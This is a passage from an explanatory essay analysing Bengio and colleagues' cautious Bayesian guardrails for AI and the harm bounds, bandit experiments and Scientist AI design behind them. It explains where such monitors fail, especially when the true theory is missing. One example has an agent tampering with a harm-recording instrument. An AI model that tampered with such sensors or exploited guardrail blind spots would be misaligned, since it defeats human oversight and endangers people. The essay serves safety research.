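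with the sums running over the observations that are possible under the truth. On average, then, the odds against the truth do not rise. The same goes for one divided by the posterior on the truth, which is just those odds plus one. Mathematicians call a quantity that does not rise on average a supermartingale, and an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high a non-negative one can climb. The chance that it ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had more than a 1 in $k$ chance of rising $k$-fold, an investor could make an expected profit by buying it and waiting, which is impossible if the price does not rise on average.

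Proposition 4.2 follows directly. Let $\delta$ be the small chance of failure that one is willing to accept. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior on the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, however long the process runs. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never drops below 0.05%.

Dividing the largest product $p_\tau h_\tau$ by $\delta$ times the prior on the truth turns this into a bound on harm (Proposition 4.3), but the bound is usually too loose to use. With a prior of 1% and a $\delta$ of 5%, the bound is 2,000 times the largest product. In the example with three theories, that gives an upper limit of 90 on a number that cannot exceed 1.

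Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 do better by keeping a shortlist. Rank the theories by posterior. A theory goes on the shortlist if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, A and B make the shortlist, but C does not, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 of the total. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, all three do. If

$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\tau^*)$$

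then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is on the shortlist at every moment. The reason is that the total posterior never exceeds one, so any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ qualifies. The highest probability of harm on the shortlist is then at least as high as the true one. The guarantee covers all times and all proposed actions together, and it needs no minimum amount of data.

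The designers choose $\delta$ and $\alpha$, but they don't know $P(\tau^*)$, the prior on the true theory, because they don't know which theory is true. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which Cohen wrote with Hutter and Neel Nanda, had already used the same kind of shortlist for a system that imitates a human demonstrator. It advises setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior on the true demonstrator, which the programmers must estimate. If they guess too high, the true theory may drop off the shortlist without anyone noticing. A guess that is too low fills the shortlist with far-fetched theories, so the guardrail blocks almost everything.

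Bengio and colleagues apply the shortlist to a problem that averaging handles badly. Suppose one theory tracks whether harm occurred, and a second tracks whether some instrument recorded harm. As long as the instrument works, the two make identical predictions, so no data can separate them. Once an agent tampers with the instrument, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories are very likely to be on the shortlist until the tampering occurs. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

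### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, like those of a row of slot machines, and receives a reward from the arm it picks. Their version has 10 arms, each with 10 visible features that are either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones, the reward vector, determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible reward vectors and updates these probabilities after each reward.

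If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. This is meant to imitate cases such as a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. At each step, a guardrail removes the arms whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit $C$, and the episode ends if no arm is left. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

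| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true reward vector | Almost no deaths at low $C$, but many at $C = 0.1$ |
| Averaging | Posterior average | No deaths at low $C$, frequent deaths at higher $C$, usually less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | Theory with the largest product | Very cautious, though its assumptions do not hold here |
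| Proposition 4.5 | Highest estimate on the shortlist | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |

Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent often died at $C = 0.1$ because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

The shortlist guardrail showed the tradeoff between deaths and reward most clearly. With $\alpha$ close to 0 it rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1 it rejected almost none, and the agent died often. Reward rose with $\alpha$ until early deaths began to cut episodes short. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as plain averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment therefore shows that the cautious rule can be made as cautious as one likes by giving up reward, but not that it gives a better tradeoff than averaging.

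The values of $\alpha$ that let the agent act at all may also fall outside the theorem's guarantee. Every reward vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so a $\delta$ of 5% requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above 1/1,024. In a separate run without guardrails, Bengio and colleagues found that the highest estimate on the shortlist still exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually produced an underestimate.

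The true reward vector was always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment measures the downside of caution only when the hypothesis space is complete. It cannot show what happens when the true vector is missing.

### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to cases where the set of theories lacks the true one. The best-fitting theories, those with the least relative entropy to the truth, then take the true theory's place in the result.

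The harm bound does not survive this substitution in a useful form. Let $\tau^\circ$ be the best-fitting theory, and suppose it has the highest posterior. The same two inequalities now give

$$h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; h_{\tau^\circ}$$

The guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the risk according to the best-fitting theory, but this no longer bounds the true risk $h_{\tau^*}$. Bounding the true risk would also require assuming that the best-fitting theory does not understate the harm, and when the harm is rare, a good fit to ordinary data is no evidence for that assumption.

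The problem is worse when two theories fit equally well. An appendix to the paper proves that, for a fair coin and two wrong theories with opposite biases, the posterior swings between the theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. If an action has a 50% risk under one theory and a 0.1% risk under the other, a guardrail that picks the largest product would alternate between blocking the action and allowing it, even though the action had not changed.

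Bengio and colleagues offer no such adaptation for dependent data, and the first step of the proof fails when the true theory is missing. The average multiplier was at most one because the true theory generated the data. Suppose the coin is fair again, but the only theories put heads at 40% and at 60%, so neither is true. A head multiplies the odds of the second theory against the first by 1.5, and a tail multiplies them by 0.67. The average multiplier is 1.08, so the odds against the first theory rise by about 8% per toss on average, and by symmetry so do the odds against the second. Ville's inequality therefore no longer limits the chance that either theory drops off the shortlist.

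A variant of the exploding bandit, invented here and not in the paper, illustrates the danger. Suppose the arms have an eleventh feature that the agent cannot see and that no hypothesis includes. It adds 1 to the average reward of one arm, which the agent has not tried yet. The agent has learned enough about the ten visible features from the other arms that every surviving hypothesis puts this arm's average reward 2 standard deviations below the explosion threshold, which implies a 0.023 chance of an explosion per pull. The true average is only 1 standard deviation below the threshold, so the true chance is 0.159. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 should block the arm, but it lets the arm through because even the most alarming hypothesis on the shortlist puts the risk at 0.023. After five pulls, the chance that the bandit has exploded is 58%, compared with the 11% implied by the guardrail's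 estimate.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the theorems, concludes that misspecification voids the guarantee entirely. It also argues that the guarantee is circular, because checking that the set contains the true theory would require verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is concerned, which is the safety problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. The post is right that the theorem guarantees nothing when the set only comes close to containing the true theory. But a guardrail can still block a dangerous action when the theorem doesn't apply, and the circularity objection is weaker for a set as broad as Cohen and Hutter's, which nobody would check theory by theory.

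### How caution and breadth can cover a gap

A wrong hypothesis may be pessimistic enough to compensate for the missing correct one. In a variant of the example, the untried arm has the seventh visible feature, which none of the arms tried so far has. The agent has no evidence on whether that feature adds to the reward, so half the posterior assumes it doesn't and puts the arm's risk at 0.023, while the other half assumes it does and puts the risk at 0.159. The average is 0.091, so an averaging guardrail still allows the arm. The cautious guardrail uses 0.159 and blocks it, so the agent survives. The true risk is also 0.159, but that is because the eleventh feature adds 1 to the reward, while the seventh adds nothing.

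This is an advantage over averaging, but an unreliable one. The protection came from uncertainty about something else, and it disappears if the agent next tries a different arm with the seventh feature and learns that the feature adds no reward. More data makes the guardrail more accurate when the true theory is in the set, but if the theory is missing, more data can remove the hypotheses that happened to provide the protection. Lowering $\alpha$ would sometimes bring some of them back. However, an arm with none of the ten visible features has an average reward of zero under all 1,024 hypotheses, so no amount of caution would reveal that an eleventh feature had made it dangerous.

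Defenders of the approach would object that 1,024 reward vectors is a very narrow set. A broader set would include theories in which an arm is more dangerous than its visible features suggest, so the cautious rule would block an untried arm until somebody showed that it was safe. Cohen and Hutter prove a result of this kind. Their agent takes its most probable models of the world, enough to cover a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior, such as 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be human. For any event in a broad class, some setting of $\beta$ makes it very unlikely that the agent will ever be the first to cause that event, even if the designers don't know how to describe it.

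This is possible because a broad enough set contains, for each model of the world, a near-copy that is identical until the event first happens and disastrous afterwards. No data can rule out the near-copy before the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids the event. This is probably the cautious approach's best answer to the problem of unlisted causes, because the agent treats novelty itself as a warning. The proof still assumes that the true environment is in the set, but this assumption is much milder for a set that contains every computable theory than for a list that engineers wrote.

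The first problem with such a broad set is computation. Cohen and Hutter cannot guarantee that the posterior can be computed, and they describe their agent as an idealisation. Bengio and colleagues plan to approximate the posterior with neural networks, but they note that existing methods have handled only domain-specific theories, whose descriptions are far shorter than a theory of the world would need.

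An approximation can also lose theories that the set does contain, which Bengio calls the really serious danger. A network may give almost no weight to a theory whose exact posterior is high, and sampling theories from the network will not reveal the mistake, because that theory almost never comes up. He proposes to search more widely during training and to make sure that the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. The network could then miss only theories that "humans also miss", but these are exactly the theories that make up the unknown part of completeness uncertainty. More computing power helps with a theory that the network has overlooked, but not with one that is missing from the set. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio writes that the estimates can improve with more computation alone, by which he means that they approach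 the exact posterior. He states separately that the bounds assume "a sufficiently broad prior".

The other drawback is overcaution. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and a $\delta$ of 5% requires an $\alpha$ below $4 \times 10^{-32}$. Evidence can still push false theories below that cutoff, because each observation multiplies the odds against them. A rival that starts with the same probability as the true theory and loses 0.0036 nats per observation, as hypothesis B did in the earlier machine example, falls below the cutoff after about 20,000 observations. But a rival that predicts every observation correctly and is wrong only about the harm never falls at all. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, because some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still count harmless actions as harmful, and the guardrail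 would then block those actions indefinitely. They suggest, following Cohen and Hutter, that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are safe. That works for actions a mentor is willing to try, which excludes the new and powerful ones for which people would most want a guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues also list an open problem whose solution might relax the assumption that the set contains the true theory. A complete theory of the world is too large to compute with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. For the plant with generators in its basement, the set might then need only a partial theory about water, stairs and electrical equipment, which could be wrong about the rest of the plant or leave it out. The paper does not derive such a bound, and even with one, the set would still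 need to contain the part about the water.

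## The case for hypotheses written in open-ended language

The harm bounds for a cautious guardrail hold only if the true theory is among its hypotheses. One response is to make the hypothesis space wide enough to leave out almost nothing. In principle, it could contain every theory that a computer can run. The Scientist AI researchers have a more practical version in mind, a neural network that estimates the probability of any statement in ordinary language. The model could then include a hazard as soon as a person or the system itself described it in a sentence.

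### Every computable theory

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a predictor that treats every computer program as a theory. Each program gives probabilities to sequences of observations, and its prior weight halves with each extra bit of length. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a set of theories of this kind. The mixture gives data $D$ the probability

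$$\xi(D) = \sum_{\tau} 2^{-\ell(\tau)}\, P_\tau(D)$$

where $\ell(\tau)$ is the length in bits of the program for theory $\tau$. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true theory's own term:

$$\xi(D) \;\ge\; 2^{-\ell(\tau^*)}\, P_{\tau^*}(D)$$

Taking logarithms shows that not knowing the true theory adds at most $\ell(\tau^*) \ln 2$ nats to the mixture's total loss over all its predictions. If the true program is 100 bits long, that is about 69 nats, even if the predictor runs forever, so the average extra loss per observation falls towards zero. Solomonoff published a convergence theorem along these lines in 1978. It doesn't require independent observations or knowledge of which program is right.

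The theorem limits only the total expected loss, though, and a guardrail has to be right about particular actions. Suppose the true chance of disaster in some new situation is one half, and the mixture puts it at one in a million. The relative entropy formula gives an expected loss of 6.2 nats for that mistake. A total of 69 nats allows eleven such mistakes, and the theorem doesn't rule out one of them at the first disaster.

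The set of computable hypotheses leaves out any law that no program can compute. This may matter little, since no well-established physical theory clearly needs such a law. The set also leaves out the exact Solomonoff predictor itself, so if that predictor affects the world, no computable theory describes the world exactly. This is a problem for a guardrail, because its answers change what an agent does next.

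Nobody can build the exact predictor. A program that has produced nothing so far may be about to make a prediction, or it may run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell which in every case. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but the user never learns how far it is from the exact answer. Even testing every program of exactly 100 bits is impractical. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ of them, and a machine that tested a billion billion per second would need 40,000 years.

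### Statements in place of programs

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues keeps the wide hypothesis space but gives up exact computation. Its basic units are statement-variables, which are true-or-false variables each named by a statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." "Hello!" does not name a variable because it claims nothing, but the statement that Yoshua said "Hello!" does.

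Variables in a hypothesis written in open-ended language get their meaning from the text, rather than from examples as in most statistical models. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that a network that has learned the language can therefore generalise to properties of the world it has never seen. For example, someone could ask it about flooded generators without first showing it any.

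The hypotheses are causal models. A causal model $W$ gives each statement-variable a finite set of causes, some random noise, and a rule that computes the variable's value from these. There are infinitely many statements, so $W$ cannot be a written list. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a program that returns the rule for any statement one asks about. The prior, $P_0$, gives every such model a probability above zero, and they suggest that it should favour short descriptions, as Solomonoff's does. Conditioning on a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations gives the posterior:

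$$P_n(\,\cdot\,) = P_0(\,\cdot \mid D_n)$$

They still assume realizability by requiring that at least one correct causal model exists. They argue that every known scientific model can be written as one of their programs, because the programs can have any length and because of the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a computer program can carry out any definite procedure). This makes the assumption far more plausible than it is for a list that engineers wrote.

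Under this design, the system also records most text as communication acts, meaning that a certain person said a certain thing at a certain time, and treats the truth of what they said as a separate, unobserved variable. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of people filling the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. The system should learn more about the people who make such claims but have no particular reason to believe the claims.

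This is an advantage over imitating human text when a cause has been omitted. A network that imitates engineers will tend to repeat the judgement in their report that a basement is safe. The new kind of predictor could treat the report as evidence about the engineers and infer that they never looked into flooding.

### How the predictor answers a question

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible, so a neural network $Q$ approximates it. $Q$ can answer a question directly or use the output of a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes latent (unobserved) statements that might bear on the question. If the question is whether a storm will damage a reactor core, the Explainer might propose "the surge overtops the sea wall" and "water reaches the generators". $Q$ estimates how likely these statements are to be true and what would follow from them, and the system averages the answers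 over several sets of proposals.

If the question involves a claim somebody has made, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true. A hazard mentioned in a document supplied with the question should therefore get some attention, even if the network assigns the author's claim a low probability.

According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the model that makes the proposals need not be trustworthy, because a neutral estimator judges them. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. This arrangement protects much less against missing proposals than against bad ones, because the estimator cannot check an argument it never receives.

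The guardrail asks about a harmful event $H$, which the designers describe in words. It compares the predicted odds of $H$ if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{do}(\text{release})) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{do}(\text{withhold}))$$

Here $c$ is the context, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and "do" means that the system sets the variable itself instead of observing it. The guardrail treats a negative difference as zero and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, then $\Delta$ is about 4.6. For an agent's actions, a cautious default action would have to replace withholding.

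In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Bengio said that this approach needs no mathematical formula for harm. If a statement about harm has several readings, the posterior averages over them, which pulls the estimated probability of harm away from zero and probably leads the guardrail to reject the request. This addresses uncertainty about what counts as harm, but not ignorance of how harm could happen. A predictor whose hypotheses don't include water reaching the generators will give "core damage" a low probability under any reading of the term.

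According to the forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, the earlier harm bounds require a countable set of theories and a well-defined harm variable, in addition to realizability. The 2026 design partly meets these two requirements by using a countable language and defining harm as an event in that language. The designers must still choose the right event, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult normative question.

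### Safety as the posterior measures it

The 2026 paper's reliance on the posterior $P_n$, instead of the true distribution $P^*$, extends to its definition of danger. Bengio and colleagues define the residual risk of a predictor $Q$ as

$$a_H(Q) = \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{do}(\text{deploy } Q \text{ with its guardrail})) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{do}(\text{always withhold}))$$

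again counting negative values as zero, and they call the predictor dangerous if this exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. Both terms use $P_n$, so the test for danger has the same blind spots as the posterior. If $P_n$ gives almost no weight to floods reaching the generators, a predictor that ignores such floods agrees with $P_n$ and counts as safe by definition. Bengio and colleagues are open about this. Whether $P_n$ recognises the relevant hazards is, they write, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

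Even a predictor that matched $P_n$ exactly would need a further condition, called guardrail-adequacy: $a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}$. The guardrail is applied to one release at a time, but many small risks can add up. If 1,000 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and these increases added, the total increase would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Anyone who deploys the system must check or assume guardrail-adequacy for the particular harm and way of using the system. Because the condition also uses $P_n$, meeting it shows only that the guardrail is adequate according to the posterior.

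The main theorem concerns predictors that have not yet reached $P_n$. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by their overall distance from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. They argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not reward errors for their consequences. They have not proved this for any specific scenario.

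They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each error has a probability of 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

A missing mechanism could produce the same 10,000 errors without any coincidence. If $P_n$ lacks the mechanism by which the messages do harm, that one gap makes every judgement wrong. Similarly, contaminated fuel made the two generators fail together, and in both cases it is a mistake to multiply the separate failure probabilities. The theorem does not count these errors because they are already in the target, so a predictor that makes them has not departed from it.

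The paper's notion of epistemic caution has the same limit. A predictor is incautious on a question if it is very confident and $P_n$ is not. With the tolerance set at 2%, for example, it fails if it gives harm a probability below 1% when $P_n$ gives it more than 2%. If $P_n$ is also overconfident, a predictor that agrees with it has not failed by this standard. Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become vanishingly rare with more training, assuming that $Q$ converges to $P_n$ on the questions that come up in use. They add that $Q$ may stay overconfident on rare questions, and compare this to established scientific theories that failed when experiments reached untested conditions. A new kind of action by an AI agent is likely to raise such a rare question.

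In his talk, Bengio suggests asking the system whether the probability of harm lies in a given range. The posterior's value is a mathematical fact, so the answer is either yes or no, and enough computation should get it right. He concludes that people can feel safe when the system confidently puts the probability of harm below a threshold. But for the machine with two wrong hypotheses, a perfect system would confidently confirm a figure about 100 times too low.

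### What a mechanism needs in order to count

A flood can affect the guardrail's answer only if the language can express it, the posterior gives it appreciable weight, and the network takes it into account when answering. A wide hypothesis space guarantees only the first condition.

Ordinary language can usually express a missing mechanism, because it can often describe the mechanism by its effects even when nobody has the right concept. A doctor in 1800 knew nothing of radioactivity but could have written that something invisible in a certain rock makes people ill. However, the questions the predictor answers have a maximum length, and the network may not interpret a sentence as its users do. Bengio says he cannot completely rule out that the meaning of latent variables drifts during training, and he proposes tests that compare the variables' meaning with the meaning an ordinary language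 model gives them.

Giving a catastrophic mechanism enough prior weight is harder than including it in the hypothesis space. Bengio and colleagues expect the mechanisms behind a difficult, harmful course of events to take up only a small part of the space of models, because most models lack the necessary structure. They use this to argue that dangerous predictors are rare. The same reasoning is a problem for a guardrail, because a complicated hazard takes more bits to describe and so starts with a low prior.

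Many hazards need no extra bits, though, which is perhaps the best argument for the design. The design requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. A model that has learned from other records that water runs downhill and that wet electrical equipment tends to fail already implies that a flooded basement could stop the generators, even if no plant has ever lost them that way. Missing such a hazard is a failure to combine known facts, and a system that has read more than any team of engineers might avoid it. The argument is weaker when the mechanism is also new, as it might be in an experiment at energies nobody has reached before. The record then contains little to combine, so the hazard keeps roughly the weight that the prior gave it.

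A 2025 forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises the problem of the pump and the warning light as an objection to the whole design. It argues that a system must either act on the world or make causal assumptions to find the right causal model. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The original poster answered that a system built on such assumptions would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist.

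The objection is too strong, because the training data would include experimental results, and Bengio and colleagues restrict their causal models so that no cause comes later than its effect. But the exchange does expose a weakness, which is that the more the system relies on people's accounts of what causes what, the more likely it is to leave out what they leave out.

The network must also take the mechanism into account when it answers. Suppose the exact posterior gives an action a 1% chance of harm, all of it through one mechanism, and suppose the network recognises the danger only when the Explainer proposes a statement describing it. (These numbers are invented.) If the Explainer proposes that statement in 1 sample out of 10,000, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss it is

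$$0.9999^{100} \approx 0.990$$

| Samples | Chance that the statement never appears |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |

With 100 samples, the estimated risk is close to zero 99 times out of 100, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% usually allows an action whose risk is ten times the limit. The system could correct for the rarity of the statement by giving it extra weight whenever it appears. That would make the average over many questions right, but 99 answers in 100 would still omit the mechanism.

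An Explainer might well propose some mechanisms this rarely. It learns by explaining data, and a disaster that has never happened explains nothing in the record. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, which should help. But the minimum affects how often such questions come up, not which causes the Explainer proposes. The Explainer may also fail to put into words a danger that the network has learned in some other form. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express as statements, so they do not claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it has learned.

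We don't yet know how serious this is in practice, because nobody has built the full system. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and worry it will arrive too late to matter.

### A base rate for surprises

The sampling calculation assumes that the network detects danger only if the Explainer names the mechanism. An exact posterior $P_n(H)$ would not have this limitation, because it also averages over every statement that nobody has mentioned, including the one about the flood. A well-trained network might approximate this average directly, in which case it would matter little whether the Explainer had named floods.

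A defender of the design can go further and have the guardrail estimate the probability of serious harm from any cause, rather than from floods or fires specifically. The training data contain many safety assessments and many reports of what happened afterwards. The rate at which people overlook hazards may be as regular as other facts about people, so a predictor could learn it without knowing what they overlook. Suppose the records cover 200 plants of a new design, and 6 of them harmed people in a way that their safety assessments had not listed. With a uniform prior over the rate, the probability of such harm at the next plant of this design is 7 in 202, or about 3.5%. A good predictor could adjust this estimate for plants with untried materials or a rushed schedule.

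This reply is strong where such records exist, but it is of limited help to the guardrail. The guardrail compares releasing with withholding, so a risk of surprises that is the same either way largely cancels out.

The base rate of harm from unknown causes can even hide known hazards. In the earlier example, releasing an answer raised the known risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and $\Delta$ was 4.6. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm from unknown causes to both sides lowers $\Delta$ to 0.09. The base rate counts against an action only if the predictor has learned that acting leads to more unexpected harm than holding back, which requires records of comparable cases in which people held back.

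A base rate also gives the same number to all actions that look alike to the predictor, just as the overall rate did for the machine's wet and dry operations. The guardrail then allows all of them or none. People could use that number to help decide whether to run the agent at all, but the guardrail cannot use it to choose which actions to stop.

The reply is weakest for harms without precedent. Suppose two reasoners each look at 1,000 comparable cases, none of which did serious harm. The first initially expects harm in about 1% of cases and the second in about 0.01%, and both put most of their prior on rates very close to zero. (Their priors are beta distributions with parameters 0.01 and 1, and 0.0001 and 1.) After seeing the cases, the first puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 and the second at 1 in 10 million. Both estimates have fallen about a thousandfold, but they still differ by a factor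 of a hundred. The clean record is also very weak evidence about who is right, because the first reasoner gave it a 93% chance in advance and the second gave it 99.9%.

One could look for precedents in a wider class, for example by extrapolating from small accidents to enormous ones. Suppose a century brings 100 accidents that kill at least ten people. If the frequency is inversely proportional to the death toll, we should expect one accident per century with at least 1,000 deaths and $10^{-6}$ per century with at least a billion. If the frequency falls a little more slowly, as the inverse of the death toll to the power 0.8, the expected numbers are 2.5 and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. A century of records could hardly show whether the expected number of accidents with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 or 2.5, yet the two estimates for the largest disasters differ by a factor of 40. Both estimates also assume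 that the largest disasters happen in the same way as the small accidents. For human extinction, the record is even less informative, since nobody would survive to record a case.

Requiring the future to follow the same mechanisms as the past does not fill this gap, because the mechanism behind a new kind of disaster may have existed all along without causing one that people recorded. The predictor then has no comparable cases to learn from, so its answer to "will serious harm occur, by any cause?" comes mostly from $P_0$. If $P_0$ gives shorter descriptions higher probability, the answer depends on how many bits it takes to describe the disaster, and there is no obvious reason for that to match how often such disasters happen.

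## The case for reserving probability for causes nobody has listed

Analysts can also reserve some probability for missing causes by estimating how much risk those causes carry and adding it to the total. The analysts don't need to know what the causes are, because they base the estimate on how often similar systems have failed or similar analyses have turned out wrong.

### A category for everything else

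In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, an early and influential probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, paraphrase one criticism of the study, that any analysis can cover only finitely many of an infinite number of scenarios. According to the critic, no amount of care could make the study trustworthy, because it would still omit scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick thought this was a fair point about risk analysis but a poor argument against reactors, because the alternatives to reactors have unlisted scenarios too.

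Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category called "other" to the list, containing every scenario not listed elsewhere, which makes the list complete by definition. They concede that this looks like a logical trick, but they think it is useful because it replaces the complaint that the list is incomplete with a numerical question about how often we should expect something in that category to happen. Nothing in the category has happened yet, because if it had, the analysts would have put it on the list. Kaplan and Garrick treat this as evidence, like any other record of zero events in so many years, and update on it with Bayes' theorem.

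That evidence is flawed because analysts move each scenario out of the "other" category as soon as it occurs, so the category's record is always clean. For illustration, suppose a type of plant has 1,000 accident mechanisms that nobody has thought of, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring per year. Together they cause an accident about once in ten years. After 200 years of operation, about 20 of them have occurred and are now on the list. The remaining 980 still cause an accident about once in ten years, but the "other" category shows no accidents in 200 years. An analyst who started with a uniform prior on the yearly chance of an accident from this category would now estimate it at 1 in 202, about 20 times too low.

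The analysts can avoid this by freezing the list on a given date and counting later accidents whose causes were not on it. That takes patience and honest record-keeping, but the count can then be above zero.

### What a record can support

Suppose a machine has run 1,000 times without failing. If its chance of failure per run is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when

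$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If the failure rate were above 0.003, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so 0.003 is a 95% upper bound. For large numbers of trials, the bound is about three divided by the number of trials.

This bound covers causes that nobody has listed, because the machine was exposed to them during the trials whether or not anyone knew about them. But the bound falls slowly as trials are added. Showing in this way that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The trials must also resemble future runs, so a thousand runs in dry weather put no limit on the failure rate in rain.

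When there have been some failures, their causes contain more information. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to use it, which Good published in 1953. Suppose investigators have identified the causes of 20 incidents, and six of those causes appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is

$$\frac{6}{20} = 30\%$$

This is because six of the 20 incidents (30%) each had a cause that appears in none of the other 19, so the rest of the record would not have shown it.

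Using the zero count for causes that have not yet appeared would be misleading, because they account for none of the 20 incidents by definition. Treating the record as 20 trials without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of about 14%, less than half the Good-Turing estimate.

The estimate depends on how finely the investigators classify causes. Several incidents may share the cause "valve failure", but if the investigators record which valve failed and why, all 20 causes may be unique, and the estimate rises to 100%. The estimate also covers every cause that is new to the record, including any that the analysts had already listed. It doesn't measure severity, so six small leaks give the same 30% as six near-meltdowns. To set a reserve for catastrophes, an analyst must also know how often incidents happen and what share of those with new causes are catastrophic. That share might well be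 higher than for familiar causes, because engineers design their defences against the causes they know.

### Starting from the total

*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) gives a method for including a reserve in a full PRA. Dezfuli works at NASA, where an early PRA of the Space Shuttle had fallen far short. The method adds branches for unknown causes to the fault tree, for the whole system and for its parts. These branches have nothing beneath them, so analysts cannot calculate their probabilities from component failures the way they do for the rest of the tree.

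Everett and Dezfuli therefore start from the top. Engineers usually have some belief about how often a system of a given type fails from any cause. Launch vehicles, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500, whatever its PRA shows. Let $P_T$ be the total probability of failure and $P_K$ the part due to known causes. If known and unknown causes act independently, the probability of failure from unknown causes is

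$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

In their illustration, the PRA estimate of $P_K$ is 0.1 and the engineers believe the total, $P_T$, is 0.3, which gives a $P_U$ of about 0.22. Since both inputs are uncertain, Everett and Dezfuli replace the single numbers with probability distributions, with standard deviations of 0.05 for $P_K$ and 0.1 for $P_T$. The resulting distribution for $P_U$ has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07. They assume that $P_K$ and $P_U$ are high or low together, as they might be if poor safety management raises both. Without an assumption like this, the subtraction is much harder, and they leave that problem for later work.

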